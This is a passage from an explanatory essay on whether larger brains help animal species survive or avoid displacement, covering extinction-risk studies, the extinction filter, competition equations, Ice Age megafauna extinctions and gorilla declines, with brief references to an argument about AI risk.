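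Guppies are small fish that do not feed their young, so these effects may differ in size in mammals. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello, who helped propose the trade-off between brain and gut, said she was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies and wanted to see similar work on mice.

### When a larger brain pays

The two guppy survival experiments suggest that a larger brain benefits an animal when the main causes of death are ones that behaviour can prevent. Kotrschal and colleagues propose this as a general rule. Predation is one such cause, because a clever animal can learn to avoid predators, but learning doesn't stop it from ageing.

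A large brain should also be more useful where conditions change. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, found that among more than 1,200 bird species, those living where plant growth varies more over time tend to have larger brains for their size. They could not rule out that the birds already had large brains when they moved there. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* points out that grouse live in such places all year with small brains, so a large brain isn't the only way to live there.

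The animal must also get enough energy for its brain while the brain is growing, which is when parents matter most. *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* (Song, Griesser and van Schaik, 2025) attributes much of the difference in brain size between classes of vertebrates to how much parents invest in each offspring and how warm their bodies are. A young animal that has to feed itself from birth may be unable to fuel a large, growing brain.

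Isler and van Schaik estimated that apes with brains heavier than about 700 grams could not raise young fast enough to sustain a population if mothers had no help. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* calls this limit the "gray ceiling". Human brains weigh nearly twice as much, and *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* argues that human ancestors passed the limit because others helped mothers feed and care for their children.

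Help with raising young helps animals sustain a large brain, but apes that lack this help still breed very slowly. If a population can grow by at most 3% a year and hunters start killing 5% of it annually, it will decline however clever its members are, unless they learn to avoid the hunters. A population that can grow by 30% a year could withstand the same hunting.

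## Whether large-brained species are less likely to go extinct

A large brain slows an animal's breeding, which makes a population easier to wipe out, but it also seems to help the young survive, which has the opposite effect. To find out which effect is stronger, biologists have compared the brains of species in danger with those of safe species, and the brains of extinct species with those of survivors. Among living mammals, larger brains tend to go with a higher risk of extinction, but when researchers include extinct mammals as well, larger brains go with survival.

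### Living mammals

Studies of living species usually measure extinction risk with the Red List, on which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) grades species from "least concern" to "critically endangered". Eric Abelson compared these grades with relative brain size in *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals* (2016). He found that mammals with large brains for their body size were more likely to be endangered, and that the link was strongest among small mammals. He measured 1,679 museum specimens from 160 species, according to Live Science's *Big-Brained Mammals at Greatest Risk of Extinction*. These species all came from the Americas, but *Big-brained mammals more likely to go extinct, study says* (2016) reports that he also examined a second set of more than 600 species from around the world.

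Abelson suggested that an animal with an expensive brain suffers more when food is short. He also pointed out that intelligence doesn't help against some threats, such as a bulldozer clearing the forest. But Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows* cautions that cause and effect are unclear. The Cozumel raccoon, one of Abelson's examples, had the largest relative brain size in the study and is critically endangered. Also called the pygmy raccoon, it lives on a single island off Mexico. Large mammals often evolve smaller bodies on islands, which raises their relative brain size, and a species confined to one island has nowhere else to go. So living on an island could explain both the raccoon's large relative brain size and its risk of extinction.

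Abelson's earlier results suggested the opposite. In 2012 he presented a preliminary analysis that included 147 living North American mammals, according to Gizmodo. Scientific American's *Mostly the Big-Brained Survive* reported his conclusion that, among small mammals, big-brained species might be more likely to survive. The link probably depends a good deal on which species are sampled, since its direction changed from one sample to another. Marsupials don't fit the 2016 pattern either. *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation using phylogenetic multiple imputations* found that vulnerable species had larger brains than safe ones among large marsupials, but smaller brains among small marsupials.

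*Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016) uses path analysis to study how a large brain might raise the risk of extinction. In this method, researchers draw a diagram of possible causes, with arrows running, for example, from brain size to weaning age and from weaning age to extinction risk. They then check whether the data show the correlations that the diagram implies. This helps to separate a direct effect of brain size from one that works through another trait.

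Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues compared 36 such diagrams, using data on 474 living species from 21 orders. The simplest diagram that fitted well had no arrow directly from brain size to extinction risk. Larger-brained mammals had longer pregnancies and weaned their young later, and both traits were associated with higher risk. This would explain Abelson's correlation, and the team criticizes his study for leaving such traits out.

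Their analysis couldn't detect a direct effect of brain size, but it doesn't rule one out. In a second analysis that treated the Red List grades as ordered steps, the estimated direct effect of brain mass was 0.41, with a 95% interval from −1.07 to 2.11. Negative values mean that a larger brain protects a species, so the data are consistent with either a benefit or a harm. The estimates for pregnancy and weaning were about 0.5 each, and their intervals were entirely above zero.

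The result also varied with the threat and the kind of animal. Among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise harvest, slower breeders were clearly at higher risk. Among 40 species that face habitat loss but not hunting, none of the traits predicted risk, but only 11 were officially threatened, too few to show much. Among the 94 primates, brain size predicted risk even after the researchers accounted for slow breeding. They don't explain why, but hunters might prefer large-brained primates, or those primates might be losing their forests fastest. Large brains apparently don't raise the risk for birds. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues suggest this is because mothers in many bird species have help feeding their chicks.

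*Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* (Asanbe, 2026) similarly found that species with larger brains were at higher risk in most of its main models. The study covered 314 species and used nine statistical models, one for overall Red List status and eight for particular threats, such as farming, hunting and climate change. Brain size predicted risk more consistently than body size, breeding speed or the size of a species' range.

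This is weaker evidence about intelligence than it looks, because Asanbe used brain mass rather than brain size relative to the body. Brain mass can stand in for relative brain size if the model also includes body mass, but Asanbe discarded combinations of traits that were too closely correlated, as brain mass and body mass usually are. In any model without body mass, a large brain mostly indicates a large animal. Asanbe also measured threat crudely, counting a species as threatened by hunting if the Red List mentioned hunting at all, whether hunters took a few animals or were wiping the species out.

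### Extinct carnivores and Ice Age mammals

In 2019 Abelson published a study of 224 carnivore species that lived between 40 million and 12,000 years ago, some of which are still alive. The University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* reports that species with larger brains relative to their body size were much less likely to go extinct in a given period. Doubling brain size went with considerably lower odds of extinction for an animal the size of a weasel, but made little difference in the largest tenth of species by body size.

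Humans were absent for nearly all of that time, so hunting can't explain the result. A bigger concern is that carnivore brains grew over the same period, so recent species would tend to have larger brains and also be more likely to be alive today just because they are recent. Abelson estimated the odds of dying out at a given time, which is less prone to this problem than counting which species are alive now.

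Other researchers compared the brain volumes of 291 living mammal species with those of 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, a period that includes the last Ice Age. The species came from ten orders. When the researchers fitted one line to all the species, the survivors' brains were 83% larger than those of extinct species of the same body size. The difference fell to 53% when they allowed for differences between orders, and to 14% when they fully corrected for how closely the species are related.

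The difference shrank so much because many of the extinct species with small brains were related. Giant ground sloths, the armoured glyptodonts and the giant marsupials all had small brains for their size. The largest extinct sloth in the sample weighed about 4.6 tonnes, while its largest living relative, the giant anteater, weighs about 24 kilograms. These animals also came from South America and Australia, where the extinctions were especially severe and the animals had never met human hunters. Small brains may have made them easier to kill, but so may their inexperience or their size.

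Body mass alone accounted for about 81% of the variation in which species survived, and adding brain volume raised this to 84%. Body mass mattered far more, but the improvement was large enough to justify including brain volume.

Even the 14% may be too high. The researchers fitted straight lines to the relationship between brain size and body size, but the true relationship is curved. The extinct species included animals of up to 11 tonnes, while the heaviest living species in the sample weighed under four tonnes, so the extinct giants could appear small-brained even if their brains were normal for their size.

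| Study | Species | Extinct species included | A larger brain goes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abelson, 2016 | 160 American mammals, and over 600 worldwide | no | higher risk |
| Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues | 474 mammals | no | higher risk, through slow breeding |
| Asanbe | 314 Nigerian mammals | no | higher risk |
| Abelson, 2019 | 224 carnivores | yes | lower risk, except in the largest tenth |
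| Ice Age comparison | 341 mammals | yes | lower risk |

### The extinction filter

Schowanek, Sheil and colleagues argue in *Predictors of extinction risk in large tropical forest mammals* (2026) that these studies disagree partly because they cover different lengths of time. A study of living species leaves out those that have already died out. If those were the most vulnerable, the survivors give a misleading picture of what makes a species vulnerable, an effect called the extinction filter.

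Suppose a region has ten small-brained and ten large-brained species. Humans arrive, and eight of the small-brained species and two of the large-brained ones soon die out. Thousands of years later, a biologist checks which of the survivors are threatened.

| | Small-brained | Large-brained |
|---|---|---|
| Original species | 10 | 10 |
| Died out early | 8 | 2 |
| Alive today | 2 | 8 |
| Threatened today | 0 | 3 |
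| Share of living species that are threatened | 0% | 37.5% |
| Share of original species extinct or threatened | 80% | 50% |

Over the whole period, large-brained species survived better than small-brained ones. A biologist who looked only at living species would conclude that large brains are dangerous, because three of the eight large-brained species are threatened and neither of the two small-brained species is. But those two are unusual among small-brained species. They probably had some other protection, such as living in trees or breeding fast, that still keeps them safe.

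Schowanek and colleagues used real animals to test the effect of the time period. They listed 210 mammal species, each weighing at least a kilogram, that would live in 64 tropical forests today if humans had not driven any of them out in the past 130,000 years. Eleven are extinct everywhere. The team used range maps to find which of the others survive in each region, and camera traps to find which survive at each site.

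They then compared survival among all 210 species worldwide, in a region and at a single site. Species with small brains for their body size were more likely to have disappeared at all three levels. In a second analysis, the regional comparison left out species that were extinct everywhere, and the site comparison also left out species that had disappeared from the region. Brain size then no longer predicted survival at either level.

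The link between small brains and extinction disappeared over the shorter periods, but it did not reverse as it does in the made-up example. The link between body size and extinction did reverse. Large species were more likely to die out over the full 130,000 years, but more likely to survive at individual sites today. Schowanek and colleagues suspect this is because most of the sites are at least partly inside protected areas, where rangers look after large animals.

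The two regional analyses differed only in whether they included the 11 species that are extinct everywhere. Small brains predicted regional losses only when those species were included, so the result depends on very few species. Correcting for how closely the species are related made little difference to this result. But Schowanek and colleagues also modelled brain size with a straight line, so their results could have the same bias as the Ice Age comparison.

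The filter can't explain the whole disagreement. Extinctions over the last 130,000 years mainly affected large animals, and the smallest extinct species in the Ice Age comparison weighed 11 kilograms. Abelson found the strongest link between brain size and endangerment in small mammals, which this filter would have affected least. He used a similar idea, "endangerment filtering", to explain the pattern among large American mammals, many of which are already extinct, while others have recovered under protection.

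Primates are another exception. Schowanek and colleagues left out species that live mainly in trees, because cameras on the ground rarely record them. This excluded most primates, the only group in which Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found a direct link between large brains and extinction risk. Including them might have revealed the reversal that Schowanek and colleagues did not find.

The threats have also changed. Clever behaviour may help an animal survive a new predator or a dry year, but not the destruction of its habitat. A large brain could therefore have protected species for millions of years and be little help now, even if no filter had operated. *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size* adds a possible reason for the higher risk today, at least among living carnivores. Those with relatively large brains tend to have smaller geographic ranges, which makes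 them easier to wipe out.

Together, the mammal studies give modest support to the view that larger brains helped species survive in the past. They don't support a general rule that clever species die out sooner. Large-brained mammals face danger today at least partly because they breed slowly while humans hunt them and clear their habitats.

### The argument from very old lineages

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, makes a more sweeping case against intelligence, based on much longer periods. He argues that nobody has shown that general intelligence, the ability to deal flexibly with many kinds of problems as humans do, helps a species persist. He says that the longest-lasting lineages don't have it, that mass extinctions have not spared the cleverest animals, and that it creates dangers for the species that has it. He doesn't claim that humanity is doomed, but he concludes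 that even an AI whose goals matched human ones might inherit those dangers, and that people should be cautious about building one.

Klotz's examples have lasted a long time. Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, go back roughly 3 billion years. Nautiloids, shelled relatives of the octopus, have existed for about 500 million years, horseshoe crabs for more than 450 million, sharks for more than 400 million and crocodilians for about 250 million. Horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*.

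But *Homo sapiens* is a single species, while horseshoe crabs are a lineage that has contained many. A fairer comparison would be between two lineages. Mammals have the largest brains of any vertebrates relative to their bodies, and their lineage is more than 200 million years old, not much younger than that of the crocodilians. Most mammals lack general intelligence in Klotz's sense, but their record is not evidence that large brains shorten the life of a lineage.

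Klotz also chose his examples because they survived. Ammonites, shelled relatives of the nautiloids that also lacked general intelligence, died out 66 million years ago. Nearly all other extinct lineages lacked it too. Klotz admits that his argument is open to survivorship bias, but replies that some unintelligent lineages have lasted extraordinarily long, while no intelligent one has.

Even if intelligence had no effect on how long a lineage lasts, we should expect the oldest lineage to be an unintelligent one. If only one of a million lineages were intelligent, the chance that it was also the oldest would be one in a million. Human-level intelligence also appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, so it can't have kept any lineage alive for 450 million years, however useful it is.

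The old lineages show that a group of organisms can last for hundreds of millions of years without general intelligence, but that alone doesn't cast doubt on whether intelligence helps. For that, Klotz relies on a study by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, which he says shows that large-brained mammals face a higher risk of extinction. The study's data included no extinct species, however, and Klotz doesn't mention Abelson's work on fossil carnivores, which suggests the opposite.

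### Brains and mass extinctions

A mass extinction kills a large share of the world's species in a geologically short time. Klotz treats these events as natural experiments. The last one, at the end of the Cretaceous period 66 million years ago, followed an asteroid impact and eliminated about 76% of species, including every dinosaur except some birds. Small bodies, varied diets and a habit of burrowing or living in water helped animals survive. Klotz considers it significant that paleontologists do not list brain size among these traits.

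Most of the studies he cites did not measure brains, so they could not have found an effect of intelligence, and the absence of one in their results is not evidence against it. Many trace broad patterns across marine animals such as clams and snails, whose differences in intelligence are hard to define. No animal had anything like human intelligence during the earlier mass extinctions, such as the one 252 million years ago that killed about 81% of marine species, so those events provide little evidence about whether it would have helped.

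Two lines of research do include brains from around the end of the Cretaceous. In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (2022), Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues studied early members of the placental mammals, the group that includes all living mammals except marsupials and egg-layers. They used X-ray scans to measure the brain cavities in 34 fossil skulls, half from the Paleocene (66 to 56 million years ago) and half from the Eocene (56 to 34 million years ago), and added data from earlier work.

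In the Paleocene, mammals' brains were smaller relative to their bodies than they had been in the age of the dinosaurs. Brains were growing, but bodies were growing faster as mammals took over the roles that large dinosaurs had left vacant. The researchers had expected that relative brain size either grew soon after the extinction or increased only later, after a period in which bodies and brains grew in step. In the Eocene, several groups, including early primates, carnivores and hoofed mammals, independently evolved larger brains for their size. Much of the growth was in the neocortex, a part of the brain involved in combining information from the senses and in higher cognition.

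This shows that mammals could spread through a devastated world without relatively large brains. The University of Edinburgh's *Mammals put brawn before brains after dinosaurs died out* (2022) reports the team's view that large brains did not help these mammals outlast the dinosaurs and would probably have been a handicap if the animals did not need them to find food. That is reasonable, given how much energy brains use, but Bertrand and colleagues did not test it directly, because they compared mammals from before the extinction with mammals that evolved after it. A direct test would compare the brains of Cretaceous mammals that died in the extinction with those of survivors.

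Bertrand and colleagues' fossils also show that some of the small-brained groups that had flourished in the Paleocene, such as the pantodonts, eventually died out, while the larger-brained groups included the early members of today's orders. The researchers think larger brains became more useful as ecosystems filled up and competition increased. But the successful groups also had better vision and balance, among other differences, so their survival suggests but doesn't prove that larger brains helped.

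Research on birds points towards a benefit during the end-Cretaceous extinction itself. In 2021 Christopher Torres and colleagues described a nearly complete skull of *Ichthyornis*, a bird that lived about 70 million years ago and belonged to a branch with no living descendants. According to *Bird neurocranial and body mass evolution across the end-Cretaceous mass extinction*, earlier explanations of why only the ancestors of living birds survived were hard to test because there were so few skulls of other early birds. The University of Texas at Austin's *Bird brains left other dinosaurs behind* (2021) reports that a brain shape unique to living birds and their ancestors may be why they survived when the other dinosaurs did not. *Whence the birds* explains that living birds have larger, rounder brains than other reptiles, mainly because the cerebrum and cerebellum have expanded.

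The evidence is thin, however. In Popular Science's *How bird brains thrived during a mass extinction*, Torres said that the team had skulls from only two ancient bird species, and that small bodies and beaks may also have helped birds survive. The researchers analysed body measurements from more than 2,000 living and extinct species, but had too little information about other birds of the time to judge the effect of body size. Comparing a species that survived with one that died out can't show which difference mattered if the two differ in many ways. The ancestors of today's crocodilians also survived the extinction without the enlarged brains of birds.

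Studies of early mammals and birds do not settle whether large brains helped species survive the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. They show that a relatively large brain was not essential for survival or the recovery afterwards, though it may have helped birds. They cannot show how an animal able to foresee a disaster would have fared, since none existed.

### Dangers of a species' own making

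Klotz's remaining argument, which he calls the existential risk paradox, concerns humans alone. He argues that general intelligence is the only survival strategy that creates threats to the existence of the species that uses it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture, then only about 10,000 more to develop nuclear weapons. They can now also change the climate and engineer diseases. Klotz thinks these threats follow from intelligence itself, because the understanding that lets a species control its surroundings also lets it disrupt them in ways it can't predict.

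Organisms without intelligence can also transform the planet faster than other species can adapt. Cyanobacteria, Klotz's example of durability, filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. Devonian plants probably helped cause a mass extinction. No evidence shows that either group came close to killing itself off, so humans may be unique in that respect.

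It is also unclear whether general intelligence alone is to blame. By Klotz's dates, *Homo sapiens* had it for almost 300,000 years before having any means of destroying itself. Those means came from industrial technology, which depends on large populations and stored knowledge as well as clever individuals. A species with general intelligence that never industrialized might never face that danger.

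The more serious weakness is that the argument rests on one species, which is still alive. Humans have had nuclear weapons for about 80 years. If technology gave them a 1% chance of extinction every year, they would have had a 45% chance of surviving those 80 years. If the chance were 0.01% a year, they would have had a 99% chance. Their survival so far is unsurprising at either rate, so it is weak evidence about which is closer to the truth. But over 10,000 years, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving at 0.01% a year and practically none at 1%.

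The same uncertainty applies to the objection that intelligence could prevent extinction, for example by deflecting an asteroid or curing a new disease. Klotz calls this the most compelling objection to his view, since no other species can act deliberately against a mass extinction. He answers that humans have so far created extinction risks faster than they have learned to manage them. That is a fair description of the past century, but we can't infer what intelligent species generally do from a hundred years of one species' history.

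Klotz also suggests that if intelligent species usually lasted, astronomers might expect to see signs of some beyond Earth, but they have found none. Perhaps such species tend to destroy themselves soon after they develop advanced technology, though he admits that this is speculative. A simpler possible explanation is that high intelligence hardly ever evolves, as Mayr believed, and no other intelligent species is close enough to detect.

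## How one species displaces another

The second species argument is about displacement, in which one species loses its range or resources to another, whether or not the loser dies out. Ecologists have a standard model for the simplest case, where two species need the same resources and neither attacks the other.

### The competition equations

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked out the model in the 1920s and 1930s. It has one equation for each species:

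dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − a₁₂N₂) ÷ K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − a₂₁N₁) ÷ K₂

In the first equation, N₁ is the population of species 1 and dN₁/dt is how fast it is changing. The growth rate r₁ is how fast the population would grow, per individual, if resources were unlimited. The carrying capacity K₁ is the largest population the habitat can support when species 2 is absent. The competition coefficient a₁₂ expresses members of species 2 as an equivalent number of members of species 1. If it is 0.8, ten members of species 2 take up as much of the carrying capacity as eight members of species 1 would. The bracket is the room species 1 has left to grow, and dividing it by K₁ gives that room as a fraction of the carrying capacity. If the bracket is negative, the population shrinks.

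Suppose K₁ is 100, K₂ is 80, a₁₂ is 0.8 and a₂₁ is 1.0. When species 1 is at its full 100, the bracket for a few newly arrived members of species 2 is about 80 − 100, or −20, so they die out. When species 2 is at its full 80, the bracket for a few members of species 1 is about 100 − 0.8 × 80, or 36, so they multiply. Species 2 disappears because species 1 can invade it but it can't invade species 1. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion.

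If a₂₁ falls to 0.5, each member of species 1 takes half as much from species 2. With species 1 at 100, the bracket for species 2 is 80 − 50 = 30, so species 2 can grow. The populations settle at 60 for species 1 and 50 for species 2, where both brackets are zero.

| a₁₂ | a₂₁ | Species 1 settles at | Species 2 settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 85 | 37.5 |

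In the second row, the lower a₂₁ reduces both the two species' overlap in resource use and the advantage of species 1. The third row reduces only the overlap, by halving both of the original coefficients, so species 1 keeps the same relative advantage as in the first row. Species 2 survives, though in smaller numbers. Peter Chesson's coexistence theory, which *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* summarizes, makes the same distinction. Two species can coexist if they are closely matched or if their needs differ enough, and the more their needs differ, the greater the mismatch they can tolerate.

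The University of Sheffield's *Interacting populations 1* derives two further possibilities. Species 2 can exclude species 1, or, if competition is strong in both directions, the winner can depend on the starting numbers. According to lecture notes from West Virginia University, the growth rates r₁ and r₂ affect which species wins only when the starting numbers also do.

A species can lose to a competitor that does less harm per individual but can reach much larger numbers. In a worked example from the University of Vermont's *Answers to Exercise 9* (2020), species 2 grows twice as fast as species 1, starts with twice as many individuals and does more harm per individual (1.25 against 0.5), but it still dies out. Species 1 has a carrying capacity of 3,000, so at capacity it takes up 0.5 × 3,000, or 1,500, places in a habitat that can hold only 1,000 of species 2.

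### Hunting, habitat, disease and interbreeding

The Sheffield paper illustrates its equations with Britain's red squirrels, which have declined as grey squirrels from North America spread. This is a standard example of competition, but the paper adds that squirrelpox, a virus, is also playing a significant part in the replacement. Grey squirrels carry it and rarely fall ill, while most infected red squirrels die.

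Predators and hunters remove animals directly. If they kill a fraction h of a population each year, the equation for a species without competitors becomes:

dN/dt = rN × (K − N) ÷ K − hN

The population now settles at K × (1 − h/r), and it dies out if h is as large as r. The growth rate, which hardly matters in competition, becomes critical to survival. If hunters kill 5% of a population each year, as in the earlier example, the species that can grow by 30% a year settles at 83% of its carrying capacity, while the large-brained one that can grow by only 3% dies out.

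Changing a habitat lowers the carrying capacity of the species that depend on it. In the second row of the table, species 2 survives only if K₂ is above 0.5 × 100, or 50. If clearing habitat reduces K₂ from 80 to 45, species 1 eliminates species 2, although the remaining habitat could support 45 members of species 2 without species 1.

Disease acts like hunting, except that the killer may not need any of the food or land the victim was using. A disease rarely wipes out its only host species, because it spreads less easily as hosts become scarce. It is far more dangerous when a second species carries it without getting sick, as grey squirrels do, because the carriers keep infecting the last survivors of the vulnerable species.

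A species can also disappear by interbreeding with a more numerous relative. Scotland's wildcats have mated with domestic cats for so long that almost all the cats living wild there are now hybrids. Biologists call this flow of genes from one population into another introgression. If enough of it happens, the rarer population stops existing as a distinct one, though some of its genes survive. The competition equations can't represent this because every animal in them belongs to one species or the other. Domestic cats have smaller brains than wildcats, and their advantage in Scotland is their numbers.

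### When the simpler species wins

The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. Within about four decades it had eliminated most of the island's native forest birds. It also ate the eggs and young of the Mariana crow, which no longer lives wild on Guam. Crows are among the most intelligent birds, but Guam's had evolved without any comparable predator, and the snake could climb to their nests at night. A predator that depended on the birds would have starved before eating them all, but the snake could also live on small lizards, so its numbers stayed high after the birds became rare.

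Ants have done similar damage. On Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, introduced yellow crazy ants have killed millions of red land crabs by spraying them with acid. In California, Argentine ants do not compete with coast horned lizards, but they drove out the native ants that the lizards eat. The lizards declined because they do poorly on a diet of Argentine ants.

The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, which has no nervous system, may be the most destructive invasive species. It infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians, and has probably contributed to declines in about 500 species and the extinction of several dozen.

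These cases show that a species can eliminate a cleverer one without outthinking it, provided the victim has no defence against its method. They aren't evidence that simple organisms regularly cross oceans and wipe out cleverer ones unaided, because humans carried the snake and both ants to their new homes and helped to spread the fungus by trading live amphibians.

### The large mammals of the Ice Age

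Over the last 50,000 years or so, the world lost most of its largest land animals. Of 57 species of plant-eating mammal weighing a tonne or more, only 11 survived to the year 1000, according to Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*. The dead included mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Researchers have argued for two centuries about whether humans or the climate killed them. (The previous section covered whether larger brains helped the survivors.)

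Svenning and colleagues attribute the extinctions to humans. Almost all the species lost were large animals, while few species of plants, insects and small vertebrates died out, which is hard to explain by a change in climate that affected all of them. Large mammals had also been diverse for at least 30 million years, through many earlier swings between cold and warm. The extinctions happened at very different times in different places.

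The geography of the extinctions also suggests that humans caused them. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, calculated the share of large mammals lost in each country or region. In sub-Saharan Africa, where hominins and large animals had long lived side by side, the share was never above 13%. In the Americas and Australia, where *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin to arrive, it was above 30% in all but two or three places. Human history alone accounted for 64% of the variation, and the best climate model for 20%. These figures probably overstate the amount of independent evidence, because neighbouring countries shared both their animals and their human history. The comparison is closer to one between a handful of continents than between many countries.

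Genetic evidence avoids some of that problem, because it comes from animals that are still alive. The differences between the two copies of an animal's genome can be used to estimate how large its ancestors' population was. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used this method to reconstruct the population histories of 139 large species. Of these, 91% declined, whereas some should have become more common if climate or chance had removed their competitors. The declines became universal on every landmass between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and the spread of *Homo sapiens* fits this timing better than climate does. The researchers estimate that the total number of large animals has fallen by 92 to 95% in 50,000 years.

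*Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline* (Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues, 2026), the newest global study, uses a computer simulation of about 2,000 mammal species. In the simulation, the harsh climate at the peak of the last Ice Age weakened the large mammals, and the spread of modern humans then drove mammoths, mastodons and giant sloths to extinction. This result depends on assumptions about how people hunted, so it is stronger evidence that the extinctions could have happened this way than that they did.

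Direct evidence of hunting is more contentious. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere* describes a 2026 study of 50 archaeological sites, led by Ben Potter and James Chatters. They compared the bones at early campsites with the animals expected nearby, and concluded that 83 to 88% of people's food came from large plant-eaters such as mammoths and ground sloths. Although these animals were rare in the landscape, their bones dominated the campsites, where rabbits hardly appeared. The extinctions also followed people south. Mammoths and horses had disappeared from Alaska by about 13,300 years ago, the large mammals of Clovis-era North America by 12,800, and the last ground sloths and elephant-like gomphotheres of South America by 11,600.

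Metin Eren and his colleagues reject the view that the Clovis people, who lived across North America about 13,000 years ago, hunted large animals. According to Archaeology's *Did Clovis People Hunt Large Animals?* (2026), Eren argues that nobody can tell from the remains whether people killed a mammoth or found it dead. The chemistry of a Clovis infant's bones had suggested that the mother ate enormous amounts of meat. Eren thinks no one could digest so much protein, and that the chemical signal may have come from eating maggots. In Popular Archaeology's *Were Clovis foragers in Late Pleistocene North America big-game hunters*, he concludes that there is no definitive evidence that humans had any role in the extinction of North America's mammoths and their relatives.

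Eren's objection also applies to Potter's figures, since scavengers would leave mammoth bones at their camps too. But people who got most of their food by scavenging would have needed a steady supply of fresh carcasses of a rare animal, so hunting seems more likely. The objection also concerns individual sites and doesn't affect the genetic evidence or the pattern of losses across continents.

Evidence from Africa is mixed on whether humans caused the decline of large animals. The continent's largest plant-eaters had been declining for about 4 million years, since long before any hominin could have hunted them, according to *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse*. In southern Africa, however, Barkai (2026), in *Prey size and putatively fat-rich prey decline*, found that hunters' kills became smaller over the last quarter of a million years.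 Animals heavier than a tonne fell from about half of the prey by weight to 8%. Overhunting would produce this pattern, but most of the older sites are on the coast and most of the later ones are inland, so some of the change may reflect where archaeologists dug.

Researchers remain divided over what caused the late Quaternary megafauna extinctions. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviewed 360 papers, of which 82 mainly blamed humans, 82 mainly blamed climate and 71 blamed both. These counts don't settle the question, but the split varies by field and region. In ecology journals, 36% of papers favoured humans and 17% climate, while in journals of Quaternary science, which study Ice Age climates and sediments, 31% favoured climate and 15% humans. Most archaeology papers named no main cause. Global studies overwhelmingly blamed humans, as did nearly all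 studies of islands, while climate was the leading explanation in Eurasia and the Arctic. A study of one region can easily miss a pattern that only appears when continents are compared, though it may be right about the species that lived there.

Even sophisticated analyses still differ on whether climate or humans caused the late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions. *Destructive by nature?* contrasts an analysis by Stewart and colleagues, which attributes them to climate, with *Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion* (2023), which attributes them to humans. On balance, humans were probably the main cause worldwide, and climate made some species easier to wipe out.

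They would not have had to kill many animals to do it. At the same rates of 3% growth and 5% hunting, a population of 10,000 mammoths would be gone within about five centuries, without anyone intending it. Potter also points out that the adults of these species had no natural predators, so they would not have learned to be wary of people.

### Gorillas and the land they live on

Gorillas are the standard example in the argument about AI, and people are responsible for most of their decline. Western lowland gorillas, by far the most numerous subspecies, numbered about 360,000 in 2013 and were declining by about 2.7% a year, a rate that halves a population in about 25 years. Only a few thousand Grauer's gorillas remain in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, and about 300 Cross River gorillas remain on the border between Nigeria and Cameroon.

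Hunters kill gorillas for meat, and snares meant for antelope and pigs injure or kill others. Ebola killed thousands of gorillas in the early 2000s. Farmers and miners clear the forest, and loggers build roads that let hunters reach animals that were once too remote. The people involved want meat, timber, metal or farmland, and almost none of them want to get rid of gorillas.

People hunt some species deliberately, but much of the other harm they do to species is a by-product of feeding themselves and moving around. Crops and pasture cover nearly half of the world's habitable land, and a farmer who clears a forest rarely knows which species live only there. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,569 vertebrate species that live only on islands. About 3% have died out since 1500 and another 34%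 are at risk, compared with 0.3% and 19% of other land vertebrates. The most common threats are farming, hunting and other harvesting, and invasive species. Rats and cats, which came with people on their voyages, are among the worst invaders.

Mountain gorillas, unlike other gorillas, have grown in number, from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000 now. They are no more intelligent than they were then, but rangers protect them, vets treat them and tourists pay to see them. Several other large animals have recovered for similar reasons. Svenning and colleagues report that Europe's wolf population has grown more than eighteenfold since the early 1960s, and its beavers and bison more than 160-fold, as people became more willing to tolerate them.

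### The species that prosper

Some animals have benefited greatly from human dominance. Comparing them with close relatives that did badly is more informative than comparing distant species such as rats and rhinoceroses, because close relatives have similar bodies and brains.

| Did well | Did badly | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cattle (about 1.5 billion) | Aurochs, their wild ancestor (extinct since 1627) | People feed and breed cattle for meat, milk and work |
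| Dogs (hundreds of millions) | Wolves (a few hundred thousand) | Dogs help people, while wolves kill livestock |
| Black rat (now on most of the world's island groups) | Maclear's rat of Christmas Island (extinct by about 1904) | Black rats travel on ships, and probably brought a disease to the island |
| House crow (has reached East Africa by ship from Asia) | Hawaiian crow (died out in the wild in 2002) | House crows live on refuse, while Hawaiian crows needed native forest |

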